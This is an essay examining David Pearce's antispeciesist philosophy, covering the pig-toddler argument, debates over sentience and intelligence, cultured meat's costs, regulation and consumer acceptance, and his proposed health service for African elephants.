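# David Pearce's antispeciesism and "high-tech Jainism"

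## David Pearce and his argument against speciesism

David Pearce (born 1959) is a British philosopher who argues that humanity should use biotechnology to end suffering in every creature capable of it. He first set out the idea in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto he published online in 1995. In 1998 he and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association, now Humanity+, to promote using technology to improve human bodies and minds. Pearce is a vegan and a negative utilitarian, meaning he regards preventing and ending suffering as the overriding moral duty, whereas a classical utilitarian weighs suffering against happiness. He calls the resulting ethic "high-tech Jainism", after the Indian religion whose followers try not to harm even insects.

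Pearce calls his practical programme the abolitionist project. In *The Abolitionist Project*, a talk on his website HedWeb, he predicts that "gradients" of well-being will motivate our descendants. They would still feel better or worse from one moment to the next, but never worse than hedonic zero, the neutral point between pleasant and unpleasant experience. In *A World Without Suffering?* (2011), an interview with the Brazilian institute Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, Pearce distinguished his use of "abolitionist" from its other meaning in animal ethics. The American legal scholar Gary Francione uses the word for ending the status of animals as property. A person can hold either view without the other. For example, someone might want to free every farm animal but leave wild animals to disease and hunger, or to breed animals that never suffer but still have owners.

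Critics of negative utilitarianism object that its followers ought to welcome the end of the world, since the dead do not suffer. In *Social Media Unsorted Postings*, Pearce replied to one such critic, the philosopher Toby Ord, that classical utilitarianism faces a similar objection, since a consistent follower would have to convert Ord and the rest of civilisation into "utilitronium", matter arranged to hold as much pleasure as possible. Pearce's case against speciesism depends on neither doctrine, so anyone who thinks that suffering matters at all can consider it.

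### The argument

Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. The philosopher Oscar Horta credits Richard Ryder with coining the word in 1970, and Peter Singer then made it famous. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1986) asks for equal consideration of interests, not identical treatment. A pig, for example, has no use for a vote but a strong interest in not being hurt, so considering its interests equally can lead to very different treatment. A person can also be speciesist without being hostile to animals. Horta gives the example of a vegan who harms no animal but gives only to human charities because he believes our own species comes first. On Horta's definition, that vegan is a speciesist, and so is a person who cares about dogs but not pigs.

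Pearce's main statement is the essay "The Antispeciesist Revolution", which Pearce's own index of his writings dates to 2012. Its central claim is that "conscious beings of equivalent sentience deserve equal care and respect", provided that other things are equal. Sentience here is the capacity to have experiences, above all pleasant and unpleasant ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. It is wrong to harm people, or to care less about them, merely because of their race or sex. Those differences are real but morally irrelevant.
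2. Sentience is relevant, because only a being that can feel has a welfare that others can damage or improve.
3. Species membership taken alone is as irrelevant as race or sex.
4. So, other things being equal, beings of equivalent sentience deserve equal care and respect, whatever their species.
5. Many of the animals that people farm and kill, pigs among them, are about as sentient as small children.
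6. So those animals deserve about as much care and respect as small children.

The comparison of pigs with children is a factual claim that scientific evidence could overturn. The rest of the argument is ethical, and Pearce further defends the impartiality behind it in comments he wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, later collected as HedWeb's *Overcoming Anthropocentric Bias* (2013). He reasons that my agony is bad for me, and that I know this as surely as I know anything. No place or time is privileged in science, so the impression that my agony matters more than yours is an illusion of perspective, which evolution favoured because it helped our ancestors reproduce. He concludes that equivalent agony is bad wherever it occurs. Pearce admits that he is trying to get round David Hume's rule that no "ought" follows from an "is", and that the argument needs more work. It does not yet explain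 why a stranger's pain gives a person a reason to act, even if she agrees that her own pain has no special place in the universe. Most people, however, already accept that a human stranger's pain gives them such a reason, so for them the dispute is only about whose pain also does.

Pearce does not claim that all species are equal, or that a mosquito's well-being matters as much as a toddler's. In *All of davidpearce's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts on the forum LessWrong, he wrote that every human is more sentient than every *Anopheles* mosquito, the kind that carries malaria. Species is therefore a reliable sign of sentience in this case, and knowing it is enough to decide for the human when the interests of the two conflict irreconcilably. Pearce disagrees with the speciesist about pigs, because he believes that most pigs are more sentient than some humans, while the speciesist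 would still put those humans first.

### The pig and the toddler

Pearce's standard example compares a pig with a human child of about two who cannot yet talk. He says the two are roughly equal in intelligence and in the capacity to suffer, and he thinks the capacity to suffer is what counts. Nobody believes that a toddler's pain matters less because the toddler cannot speak or reason. Yet, as he told Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, people do things to millions of pigs that would earn a life sentence if the victims were human. Some difference between pig and toddler would have to justify treating them so differently, and it cannot be language, because the toddler cannot talk either.

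The usual argument for valuing a toddler above a pig is that the toddler will normally grow into an adult who can reason, plan and take responsibility, and the pig never will. Pearce replies with the case of a child who has a progressive disease and will not live to a third birthday. That child is no more likely than the pig to develop adult reason, but parents and doctors do not think the child less worthy of love and care. Pearce concludes that we value small children for what they are now.

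This reply works only on people who share the conviction about the dying child. When Pearce put the case on LessWrong, a commenter called Vaniver answered that potential did matter most, and that he would not object to a quick end for a young child in that condition. Few people would go so far. Pearce also appeals to our devotion to the dying child, yet in the same discussion he described the care of a boy born with most of his brain missing as heart-warming but "irrational altruism" by antispeciesist standards. His position is consistent, since the dying child can feel a great deal and the boy could feel little or nothing. But people who feel bound to care for both children are not guided by sentience alone, so their feelings about the dying child are weaker evidence for his principle than he supposes.

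Some philosophers defend the appeal to potential by applying it to the species instead of the individual. On this view, the dying toddler has full moral standing because it belongs to a species whose members typically reason. Horta replies that this still bases moral standing on species membership alone, because the child is to benefit from abilities that only other people have. Conversely, if a pig were born with a child's intelligence and the ability to speak, it would be strange to deny her protection because other pigs cannot talk.

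### Does intensity of feeling track intelligence?

Pearce rejects the common assumption that humans are more conscious than other animals because they are more intelligent, and that a pig's pain must therefore be less intense than a person's. His first evidence comes from introspection. Agony and panic are among the most intense experiences a person can have, and they leave almost no room for thought. Producing a sentence or proving a theorem takes far more intelligence, but the experience of doing so is so faint that we can hardly observe it.

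Pearce also cites evidence about the limbic system, an ancient group of brain structures that is involved in emotion and that humans share with other mammals. In microelectrode studies, surgeons stimulate or record from small regions of the brain in awake patients, who can report what they feel. Pearce takes these studies to confirm that the limbic system underlies our most intense experiences and that the newer structures behind grammar do not. On HedWeb, he also argues from genetics. Some mutations of the gene SCN9A abolish the capacity to feel pain, while other variants make a person unusually sensitive to it. The gene has no particular connection to the mutations that helped make language possible.

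All this makes a good case that a state can be intense without being intellectual, but it doesn't show that a less intelligent animal can have states as intense as ours. A person in agony has the same large human brain as a person proving a theorem, and the patient who reports a surge of fear under the electrode has a working cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. The cortex might amplify the fear or be necessary for feeling it at all. Pearce notes that people without a functioning insular cortex, one region that researchers have linked to felt emotion, can still have intensely unpleasant experiences. That counts against the insular cortex playing this role, but doesn't rule out other regions.

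The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, known for his work on how brains detect and respond to threats, is a serious opponent of Pearce's argument. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Joseph LeDoux’s theories on consciousness and emotions* (2019), he doubts that animal consciousness is like ours. LeDoux distinguishes the old circuits that make an animal freeze or flee from the conscious feeling of fear, which he thinks the cortex constructs. If he is right, shared limbic anatomy is much weaker evidence of shared feeling than of shared behaviour.

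Experiments on rats complicate both positions. Shiller (2022), in *What might decorticate rats tell us about the distribution of consciousness?*, reviewed studies of rats whose cortex had been removed and found that they still did many things that look conscious. Perhaps rats do not use conscious experience to guide their behaviour as we do, in which case Pearce loses some of his behavioural evidence. Or perhaps consciousness in rats depends on different mechanisms from ours, which would help his argument because a small cortex would then not indicate less vivid experience.

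Opinion has moved towards Pearce on the simpler question of whether other mammals feel anything. In the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness (2024), a group of scientists and philosophers found strong scientific support for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and a realistic possibility of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Consciousness* observes that researchers use animals as models of human pain, fear and depression, and the value of some of that work is hard to explain if the animals feel nothing. The claim that a pig can suffer is therefore well supported, but none of this evidence measures how much it suffers, so the claim that it suffers as intensely as a toddler is a reasonable guess.

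A related objection holds that only self-aware beings count morally. On LessWrong, the commenter Said Achmiz argued that chickens don't count because they lack a concept of themselves, and he accepted the same conclusion about very young humans. Pearce replied that adults in a blind panic cannot reflect on themselves, yet nobody thinks their panic stops being terrible. Achmiz said he had kept his self-concept throughout his own panic attacks. Even if his experience was typical, he would still need to explain why a concept of self should be what makes pain bad, and he had also said he would prefer dogs not to be tortured.

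### The case for favouring humans

A defender of human priority can argue for it without finding a trait that all humans have and all other animals lack. The British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that we don't need to justify caring more about human beings from a cosmic point of view, because there is no such point of view. He saw ethics as a human practice in which "it's a human being" is a reason that people understand and act on without further proof, much as "she is my daughter" is. This account fully includes the infant, the dying toddler and the boy without most of his brain, which matches what most people believe better than any test of ability does.

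Horta says Williams's position assumes what it set out to prove. A racist could say "he's one of us" with the same confidence, and many have. Horta also asks us to imagine choosing a world before birth without knowing which animal we will be. Since nonhuman animals vastly outnumber humans, hardly anyone would choose a world in which human interests always come first. Williams's defenders can reply that this experiment assumes the impartiality they reject. Horta further argues, without assuming impartiality, that when we decide whom to take into account, we are deciding whose good or harm will influence what we do, and that the capacity to be harmed is plainly relevant to that decision in a way that the ability to interbreed with *Homo sapiens* is not.

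The comparison with family loyalty supports Pearce's case against harming animals, but it counts against the stronger demand for equal *care*. A mother may feed her own child before a stranger's, but she may not injure the stranger's child because she enjoys it. Similarly, partiality toward humans gives some justification for helping them first, but it does not justify inflicting severe pain on animals for a minor human benefit.

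### "Other things being equal"

Larks, another LessWrong commenter, objected early on to the qualification "other things being equal" in Pearce's principle, arguing that a speciesist could accept the wording and add species to the list of things that must be equal. Pearce, posting as davidpearce, replied that a racist could do the same with race, and offered to drop the phrase. Larks answered that the principle is plainly false without it, since moral people deserve more respect than immoral people of equal sentience.

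The philosopher A. Y. Lee writes that traits that vary between species may matter morally, but which kind of creature has a given trait does not. On this view, species itself is never morally relevant, though other factors may be. Promises, family ties, a victim's plans for the future and the effects on bystanders might all justify treating two equally sentient beings differently, and Pearce's principle does not settle which of them do.

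"Equivalent sentience" also needs to be defined. Pearce's one attempt to measure it relies on neuron counts. If one animal's pain centre has 100,000 connected neurons and another's has 25,000 of the same type, with the same structure and gene activity, he would expect the larger centre to be capable of worse pain. No two species meet such strict conditions. Pearce also disliked the implication that a sperm whale, whose limbic system is larger than ours, might feel pain more intensely than any human. He left the question open and said he hoped he was wrong.

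Even a ranking would not be enough for hard choices. A farmer or legislator who knows that a pig is more sentient than a hen still does not know how many suffering hens are as bad as one suffering pig. Suffering also differs in more than intensity. Pearce grants that adult humans can be distressed by a far wider range of things than other animals, which he attributes to the connections between the limbic system and the cortex. A woman with a broken leg may dread losing her job, while a pig with a similar injury may feel equal pain and have no idea that it will ever end. Pearce's principle gives clear answers when two beings are close or very far apart in sentience, but little help in between.

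### Insects and computers

Pearce extends moral concern to insects but gives priority to animals with unified minds. He thinks that insects' ganglia, the clusters of nerve cells in each part of the body, may well feel pain, and he favours erring on the side of caution. But he doubts that an insect is a single subject, citing locusts whose heads can go on feeding while a predator eats the other end. The example is weaker than he suggests, because he treats insects as lacking a central nervous system when they have one, made up of a brain joined to the ganglia by a nerve cord. He thinks existing methods could already phase out suffering in the higher vertebrates, but he expects that helping insects will require the technology of the next century or later.

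Pearce excludes digital computers altogether, for a similar reason. A person looking at a red ball experiences colour, shape and movement as one object in one mind, although separate groups of neurons process them. How the brain achieves this is the binding problem. *Avoiding Ethical Catastrophes* (Pearce, 2026), a talk to a conference on sentient beings and AI, conjectures that classical digital computers cannot solve it. Pearce reasons that without binding there is no mind and nothing that can feel pleasure or pain, so even a digital superintelligence would have "no more moral status than a rock". He thinks faster or more complex software would make no difference, just as 330 million Americans exchanging signals would not become one continental mind. The LessWrong commenter green_leaf objected that binding *is* the exchange of information between parts. On this view, having a unified mental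 state just means being a system organised in the right way, and asking for some further unity is like seeing fingers and a palm in place and asking where the hand is. Pearce replied that this defines the problem away, since it does not explain why 86 billion separate neurons are not just 86 billion specks of experience. But that puzzle arises for brains as much as for computers. Pearce can exempt brains only if they bind experience by some non-classical, quantum process, for which he has proposed a test but has no result. This is weak support for ruling out digital minds so firmly, especially since he gives insects the benefit of the doubt.

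## Farmed animals: veganism and cultured meat

Farming is the plainest case for Pearce's argument, because farmers breed, confine and kill animals on purpose and in enormous numbers. People slaughtered 87.9 billion land animals, mostly chickens, for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026), which uses data from the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO). The total rose by about 1.85% in a year, roughly twice as fast as the human population. In his slides for *The Fate of the Meat World*, a 2010 talk at Harvard, Pearce put the number of factory-farmed animals at over 50 billion a year. The FAO counts all slaughtered animals, regardless of how they were kept, so its data don't show how many came from factory farms.

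Fish are harder to count, because governments record them by weight. JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research centre, reports the FAO's latest figure as about 195 million tonnes of aquatic animals in 2024, of which farms produced 103 million. Researchers estimate the number of fish by dividing the tonnage of each species by its typical weight. *Estimating global numbers of farmed fishes killed for food annually* (Mood, Lara and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of between 78 and 171 billion farmed fish for 2019. *Estimating global numbers of fishes caught from the wild annually* (Mood and Brooke, 2024) estimates a yearly catch of 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish between 2000 and 2019. Even the lower number is about twelve wild fish for every land animal slaughtered. The website Fishcount estimates that about half of these wild fish become fishmeal and oil. Much of that feeds farmed animals, so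 a person who gives up farmed salmon may spare many small fish that she would never have eaten.

### The case for veganism

Pearce can condemn pig farming from two premises, that a pig can suffer about as much as a toddler and that the pleasure of eating pork does not outweigh the suffering that goes into it. In his interview with Instituto Humanitas Unisinos, he calls giving up animal products a "mild personal inconvenience" and notes that cooks have thousands of vegetables to choose from but only a few kinds of meat. This is convincing for someone who lives near a supermarket, but less so for a herder in dry country whose family would lose the food their goats produce from grass.

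Some of Pearce's supporting claims are weaker. He describes the traditions of the Indian subcontinent as largely vegan, but most Indian vegetarians drink milk, and he wants to end dairy farming too. He also argues that Western demand for meat raises the price of grain and so starves the poor, citing Ethiopia, which exported grain for cattle feed while its people died. Feeding grain to animals wastes most of its calories, but war and government policy did much to cause Ethiopia's famines.

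Pearce does not expect the meat industry to reform itself. He thinks companies have a legal duty to maximise profit, so a costly welfare measure would be unlawful. That overstates the law, which generally leaves directors much discretion. He argues more convincingly that a firm that spends more on its animals than its rivals do will tend to lose business to them, however kind its managers are.

### The Logic of the Larder

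Some meat eaters reply that farming benefits animals, because a pig bred for bacon would not exist if nobody ate bacon, and a short life is better than none. This argument is known as the Logic of the Larder.

Pearce answers that the same reasoning would allow people to breed babies for food or slavery. Nobody thinks that parents may kill a child because they gave it life. He also denies that the animals' lives are worth living, because he believes factory-farmed animals spend almost their whole lives below hedonic zero. He points out that many are so distressed that farmers have to stop them from mutilating themselves.

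The second answer works only against factory farms. A cow that grazes outdoors for several years and dies without warning may well have had a good life, so Pearce has to rely on the comparison with babies and slaves to argue against her owner. Many people will say that killing a human being is a different kind of wrong. An antispeciesist can't say that just because the victim is human, but he can hold that most people lose more by dying than a cow does, because they have plans and expectations. The philosopher Josh Milburn notes in *Chewing over in vitro meat* (2016) that Peter Singer accepts, somewhat reluctantly, that killing certain animals can be permissible if equally happy ones replace them. So the Larder argument fails as a defence of the farms that produce most pork and chicken, but it is still disputed for the few farms whose animals live well.

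### Two tracks and a ban

Pearce doubts that such arguments will change enough people's diets. He says that many or most people, if pressed, will agree that factory farming is cruel, then shrug and carry on eating meat. On one of his Harvard slides, he asked whether moral argument alone could overcome self-serving bias, and answered "Maybe not."

In 2011 he therefore proposed what he called a twin-track strategy. Campaigners would go on making the moral case, using undercover films from farms and slaughterhouses. Meanwhile, scientists would develop cultured meat, grown from animal cells without raising and slaughtering an animal, as a "fallback option" for people unmoved by the moral case. Pearce admitted that the idea made him queasy, because meat of any kind makes him think of Auschwitz. He still supported it because it would let "the morally apathetic" eat without cruelty too. He predicted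 that once most of the world had become vegan or switched to cultured meat, international law would forbid rearing sentient beings for food, as it now forbids slavery.

Pearce still holds to both tracks fifteen years later, but cultured meat, once the fallback, has become the main hope. *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*, a manifesto dated July 2026, calls global veganism "ethically ideal" but says that "more realistically" cultured meat and other farm-free products can replace factory farming. Pearce also now demands the legal ban he predicted in 2011. The slides of his February 2026 talk state that "Animal agriculture must be outlawed" and that civilisation will be "invitrotarian – or vegan", an invitrotarian being someone whose only meat is cultured. The manifesto calls for a ban on factory farms and slaughterhouses, says fishing too has no place in a civilised society,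 and asks people to "rehabilitate the survivors". He does not say in either text that most people must change their diet first. A ban on slaughterhouses would also put the contented cow's owner out of business, so defending it requires the stronger of Pearce's two answers to the Larder argument.

### How cultured meat is made

Producers, who usually call the product "cultivated" meat, make it in five steps.

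1. **Cell line.** A technician takes a small tissue sample from an animal. Scientists select cells that keep dividing, and often adapt them to float freely in liquid so that they can fill a tank. A good line can supply many batches, so the industry needs very few donor animals.
2. **Growth medium.** The cells live in a broth of sugars, amino acids, fats, vitamins and salts. Many recipes also contain growth factors, proteins that signal to cells to multiply.
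3. **Bioreactor.** The broth and cells go into a sterile steel tank that keeps temperature and oxygen steady while the cells multiply into billions or trillions.
4. **Scaffold.** Muscle cells need something to hold on to if they are to form fibres. Some producers give them an edible structure, which matters for a steak. Producers of mince, pâté or nuggets can do without one.
5. **Harvest.** Workers separate the cells from the broth and shape them into food, often mixed with plant protein.

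This process still uses animals in two ways, one of which is as cell donors. According to *Shaping the Future Plate* (Neveceralova, Raschmanova and colleagues, 2026), the sample often comes from an animal already destined for slaughter. This makes it easier to meet food regulations, but a technician can also take cells without killing the animal.

The other is the broth, to which laboratories traditionally added fetal bovine serum because it is rich in growth factors. Slaughterhouses collect the serum from the blood of unborn calves, so a meat industry that depended on it would need a supply of slaughtered pregnant cows. The *2026 State of the Industry report* (2026) from the Good Food Institute (GFI), a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to conventional meat, describes how companies have replaced the serum. They have removed the most expensive proteins from their recipes, replacing one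 with substances made from corn starch, and three firms have reported growing cells with no added protein. Many university laboratories still lack a serum-free broth that works well, but the companies' progress makes Pearce's promise of meat without cruelty look achievable, and several companies are already close to it.

### Scale and price

Pearce forecast in 2011 that cultured meat could be scalable, healthy, cheap, and indistinguishable from animal flesh in taste and texture. He called the timing the biggest uncertainty.

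The largest cultured meat plant in operation belongs to the Australian company Vow, which grows quail cells in a 20,000-litre tank in Sydney. GFI puts the plant's capacity at up to "low hundreds" of tons a year. World meat production was 374 million tonnes in 2024, according to FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025), so the plant can make about one millionth of the world's meat.

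Believer Meats tried to build a much larger factory in North Carolina, able to produce over 10,000 tons a year. It received its final federal permit in October 2025 and filed for bankruptcy a few weeks later, after the cost of the site had grown to $154 million. Matching present meat production would take about 37,000 such factories, which would cost nearly $6 trillion at that price. FoodNavigator's *Big players in cultivated meat* (2026) reports that Meatable and SciFi Foods have closed too. Investors put $73.9 million into the sector in 2025, about half as much as the year before.

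Costs, however, have fallen a great deal. The first cultured burger, cooked in 2013, weighed 142 grams and cost €250,000. In December 2025 its maker's company, Mosa Meat, said it had cut costs by a factor of 100,000. In *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, Friedrich (2026) converts this to about €8 a pound. The arithmetic is right, but the figure is the company's own production cost, and a shop price would be higher. Several firms also say their broth now costs 20 US cents a litre or less, down more than 99% in a few years.

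It is harder to judge whether large factories would close the remaining gap. GFI found no new peer-reviewed model of production costs published in 2025. The companies PARIMA and Aleph Farms commissioned studies that gave favourable results for 5,000-litre tanks but left out details that outsiders would need to check them. In the broadest recent assessment, Zak Weston of the group Food System Innovations reviewed the cost analyses of five companies. He told Friedrich that with their current cells and broths, all five could match or undercut the price of the animal product they compete with if they produced at commercial scale. That condition is hard to meet, since most companies still work with tanks of under 1,000 litres, and Believer ran out of money just as its factory was ready to open. The studies suggest that no scientific barrier remains, which is Friedrich's view, but they can't show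 that anybody will pay for the factories. Friedrich founded GFI, and he and Weston both want the industry to succeed.

The low price of chicken also makes it harder for cultured meat to help the animals that suffer in the greatest numbers. An interviewee in AgFunderNews' *Cultivated meat deep dive* says that cultured chicken makes no sense to him unless costs fall dramatically, because ordinary chicken costs about a dollar a pound "on a good day". Beef and bluefin tuna are more expensive, so cultured versions can undercut them more easily. But one cow yields as much meat as many chickens, so a company that replaces beef spares far fewer animals per tonne sold than one that replaces chicken.

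### Permission to sell

Singapore was the first country to approve cultured meat. By February 2026 it had authorised three products and the United States five, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Where countries stand on cultivated meat regulation in 2026* (2026). Israel, Australia and New Zealand have also approved products, while the European Union had approved none by September. Despite these approvals, GFI counts only three companies that kept up steady sales through 2025.

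Pearce expected the law to turn against animal farming once an alternative existed, but several American states have so far banned cultured meat instead. Florida and Alabama passed bans in 2024, and Texas followed in June 2025. The sponsor of Alabama's law told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Fortune (2024), that nobody knew what was in the product and that meat comes from livestock raised by "hardworking farmers and ranchers". Federal regulators had already examined the safety of the products on sale. In the law review article *Meat Is Dead*, Mortazavi (2026) concludes that the bans mainly protect local producers from competition, though cultural anxiety about meat also plays a part.

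None of this refutes Pearce's timescales, which are very loose. In 2011 he said the change of diet might take centuries, or that activism and cultured meat together might bring it about "within decades". An industry that starts from a few hundred tonnes a year must double its output about twenty times to match today's meat production. If it doubled every two years, that would take forty years, and few industries grow that fast for that long. A change within decades is still possible, but nothing in the record of 2025 and 2026 makes it likely. Pearce wrote in the July manifesto that he was "still pessimistic about timescales", though he was speaking of his whole programme.

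### Would people switch?

Because so little cultured meat is on sale, most of the evidence comes from surveys. GFI's report describes one by the consumer group Euroconsumers in Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain, in which about half of respondents would try cultured meat. About 40% of people with no intention of eating less meat would try it, compared with 3% of those who had already given meat up. This is encouraging for Pearce, because cultured meat is meant for the first group. But 59% would not buy it if it cost more than ordinary meat, and people who would try it once may not eat it regularly. In an Australian survey, 26% said they would eat it regularly at home, and 69% said they would not eat it regularly.

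An experiment in Singapore comes closer to the product Pearce forecasts, one that nobody can tell from meat. Researchers at the National University of Singapore gave people ordinary chicken nuggets but told some of them that the nuggets were cultured. Those tasters accepted the nuggets less readily than people who knew they were eating chicken. When the researchers also explained the benefits of cultured meat, acceptance rose to about the level of real chicken. A perfect copy is therefore not enough by itself to win acceptance, at least while the product is new.

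Existing products are still some way from perfectly copying conventional meat. A review cited by GFI found persistent gaps in texture, protein content and fat. At a public tasting held by Upside Foods in 2024, opinions varied on how its product compared with conventional meat. More than half the tasters said they would eat it again, but only about a third intended to do so regularly. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) still listed safety, halal status and consumer trust as hurdles in November 2026. Pearce's reply to people who find cultured meat disgusting was that factory farming, with its antibiotics and diseased animals, is more disgusting. That may be true, but shoppers don't see the farm when they buy meat, whereas a "cultivated" label reminds them how the product was made.

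### Does it leave speciesism intact?

The sociologist Corey Lee Wrenn thinks animal advocates should not support cultured meat. In *If You Care about Animals, In-Vitro Meat is Not the Answer*, first published in 2012, she points out that cultured meat would do nothing for dairy cows and laying hens, which also go to slaughter when they stop being productive, or for animals in circuses and laboratories. Her deeper objection is that eating flesh, even harmlessly, still treats animals as things to eat. She compares it to giving violent men lifelike dolls to abuse. Some women might escape harm, but a society that accepted the practice would be teaching men that women are objects. She wants activists to spend their limited time and money promoting veganism instead.

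Pearce's programme already meets part of Wrenn's objection. In his 2026 manifesto he refers to "farm-free animal products" as well as meat, and a ban on slaughterhouses would protect dairy cows. Her point about circuses and laboratories shows only that an antispeciesist programme needs more than cultured meat, and Pearce has never said otherwise. The doll comparison is less persuasive than it looks, because a man who beats a doll is acting out the harm itself, whereas most people who eat a burger want the taste and would gladly do without the killing. Wrenn gives no evidence that eating cultured meat would harden anyone's attitude to animals. It could soften attitudes, since people who no longer depend on slaughter have less reason to defend it.

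Milburn takes the worry about attitudes more seriously than Pearce does, but still favours cultured meat. He grants that it may reinforce the belief that animals are food. But he argues that animals have no right that people hold correct beliefs about food, while billions of them have an urgent interest in not suffering. He suspects that advocates who would give up such a large reduction in harm to keep their message pure care more about being seen to do right than about helping. Some object that scientists harmed animals in developing the technology. He answers that we use other knowledge with an ugly history, and that destroying such knowledge would help nobody.

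Milburn is more troubled by another form of the objection. If people eat cultured pig but would be horrified by cultured human, they are still ranking humans above animals. He would permit both. Growing human muscle from a consenting donor's cells would harm no one, and a society that allowed it would no longer divide creatures into those that are for eating and those that are not. He accepts that this would meet strong resistance, and suggests that full support for it should wait until cultured animal meat is established. The proposal is consistent, but the problem it solves may be mostly imaginary. People also refuse to eat their dogs, usually because they love them, and this need not express contempt for pigs.

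The New Atlantis, an American journal of technology and society, attacked Pearce from the opposite direction. A post on its blog about his Harvard talk called part of his programme "sort-of well-intentioned lunacy". Apart from a joke about *Jurassic Park*, the post barely discussed cultured meat, and it aimed nearly all its criticism at his plan to end predation in the wild. Pearce answered in the comments that concern for all sentient beings is implicit in Buddhism and in classical utilitarianism, so the journal would have to call those lunacy too. He also asked whether it was so absurd to look for technology that could end industrial killing. One commenter wished he would stick to farm animals until humans had stopped slaughtering them. This is good tactical advice, because a person can accept everything Pearce says about factory farms and still reject his plans for lions, and presenting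 the two together makes his case against factory farming easier to dismiss.

### Technology or moral change first?

Wrenn wants attitudes to change before diets do. The main reason to doubt that this will work by itself is that the number of animals killed still grows faster than the number of people, even though philosophers have argued publicly against speciesism for half a century. Pearce's explanation is that many meat eaters already disapprove of factory farming but are unwilling to make sacrifices over it. If he is right, much of the moral change has already happened, and a cheap substitute would let people act on it.

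But cultured meat also depends on moral argument. The tasters in Singapore accepted "cultured" nuggets as readily as chicken only after someone had told them why such meat was worth having, and in GFI's own surveys, Americans respond well to hearing that no animal had to die for it. Governments and investors also need reasons to finance factories for a product that currently loses money. Moral argument and cultured meat therefore support each other.

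Pearce's 2011 plan put the ban last, after most people had changed what they eat. That order makes political sense because few voters will outlaw a food they still buy every week. In his 2026 texts, he drops the condition that diets change first. Campaigning for prohibition now would confirm the suspicion of ranchers in Texas and Alabama that cultured meat is meant to put them out of business, and would give their legislators another reason to keep it off the market.

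## Wild animals: a health service for African elephants

Most of the world's animals live in the wild, where hunger, disease, parasites and predators would still kill them if every farm closed. Pearce thinks people should help these animals too. He argues that rich countries have a duty to help starving children in poor ones, and that because some wild animals are at least as sentient as small children, people also have a duty to help them when they starve. In BLTC Research's *Compassionate Biology*, an essay he wrote in 2016 and updated in 2021, he gives the example of a passer-by who lets a child drown in a shallow pond to keep his clothes dry. Pearce thinks that is almost as bad as pushing the child in, and no better if the victim is an animal of comparable sentience.

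This step requires accepting a duty to help others as well as rejecting speciesism. Someone who believes we owe strangers nothing except to leave them alone can treat children and elephants equally by helping neither. But most people accept some duty to rescue, and most would want to pull an elephant and her calf out of a mud hole. Pearce asks them why the suffering of wild animals should matter only when a human happens to notice it.

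Few people have tried to answer Pearce. The philosopher Jeff Sebo offers a reason in *Wild Animal Ethics* (2021): animal ethicists mostly study farm animals and pets, while environmental ethicists study species and ecosystems, so both have neglected individual wild animals. Pearce instead proposes compassionate stewardship, which means managing the lives of free-living animals to reduce their suffering. He worked out one case in detail in *A Welfare State for Elephants* (2015), a journal paper he first published on his website in 2012.

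### Why elephants?

Pearce chose elephants because they are among the easiest wild animals to help. They are large and long-lived, and there are only about half a million in Africa. They eat plants, so saving one does not lead to other animals being eaten. Healthy adults have almost no predators except humans, though lions and hyenas kill calves and sick elephants. The 2012 web version of the paper calls the lions of Savuti, in Botswana, the starkest exception.

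Elephants also have a strong claim to care on Pearce's principle. They have the largest brain of any land animal, at just over five kilograms, and they can recognise themselves in a mirror and grieve for dead relatives. Pearce suggests that they may be as sentient as adult humans, but his argument relies only on the more cautious comparison with toddlers. Choosing elephants also has a tactical advantage. In the forum thread *David Pearce's latest essay* (2012), a commenter called Hedonic Treader liked the plan mainly because helping a species that children love would set a precedent for helping wild animals.

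The service would look after elephants from birth to death:

- Vets would vaccinate each elephant, sequence its genome and fit it with a chip and a GPS tracker. Staff could then watch it from a distance and mostly leave it in peace.
- Where a park had more elephants than its plants could feed, vets would give some of them contraceptives.
- Staff would protect calves, of which between 10% and 50% die in their first three years from causes that include predators, drought and disease. Pearce would also expand the existing orphanages, because calves orphaned before the age of two or three rarely survive alone.
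- Vets would treat infections such as tuberculosis, and bones that bulls break in fights. They might give beta-blockers to elephants traumatised by hunters, though few studies exist to tell them the right dose.
- In a drought, staff would dig waterholes and bring food.
- Old elephants would get false teeth. An elephant usually has six sets of molars in its life, and the last wears out in its late fifties. It can then no longer chew dry food, so it weakens and starves, and scavengers may eat it alive.

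Food is the essential part of drought relief. Elephants in a drought usually die of hunger, because they are reluctant to leave familiar water to look for food. Adding a waterhole without supplying food could therefore just change where they starve.

### What would it cost?

Pearce estimates the cost at $2.5 billion a year, or $5,000 for each of 500,000 elephants. He bases the total on his judgment that two to three billion dollars "seems plausible", not on a sum of prices, and divides it by the number of elephants to get the $5,000. The only item he prices is the package of chips, genome sequencing, vaccines, tracking and contraception, at a few hundred dollars per elephant at most. He gives no price for vets, air ambulances, dental care or food, and calls his calculations "rough and imprecise".

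The number of elephants is the more reliable input. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) keeps the official list of threatened species. Its *African elephant species now Endangered and Critically Endangered* gives a best estimate of about 415,000 elephants in 2016 for both African species together. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reports that areas without systematic surveys may hold another 117,000 to 135,000, so Pearce's half million is still a fair figure. At $5,000 per elephant, the lower count gives a bill of $2.1 billion and the higher one about $2.7 billion.

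A newer count covers only forest elephants, the smaller of the two species. IUCN's *DNA methods help uncover further African Forest Elephants* (2025) estimates that there are 135,690 (range 99,000 to 172,000). This estimate is 16% higher than the 2016 figure only because surveyors have become better at finding the elephants. Okita-Ouma and Slotow (2024), who chair IUCN's elephant specialists, scheduled a reassessment of savanna elephants for 2026.

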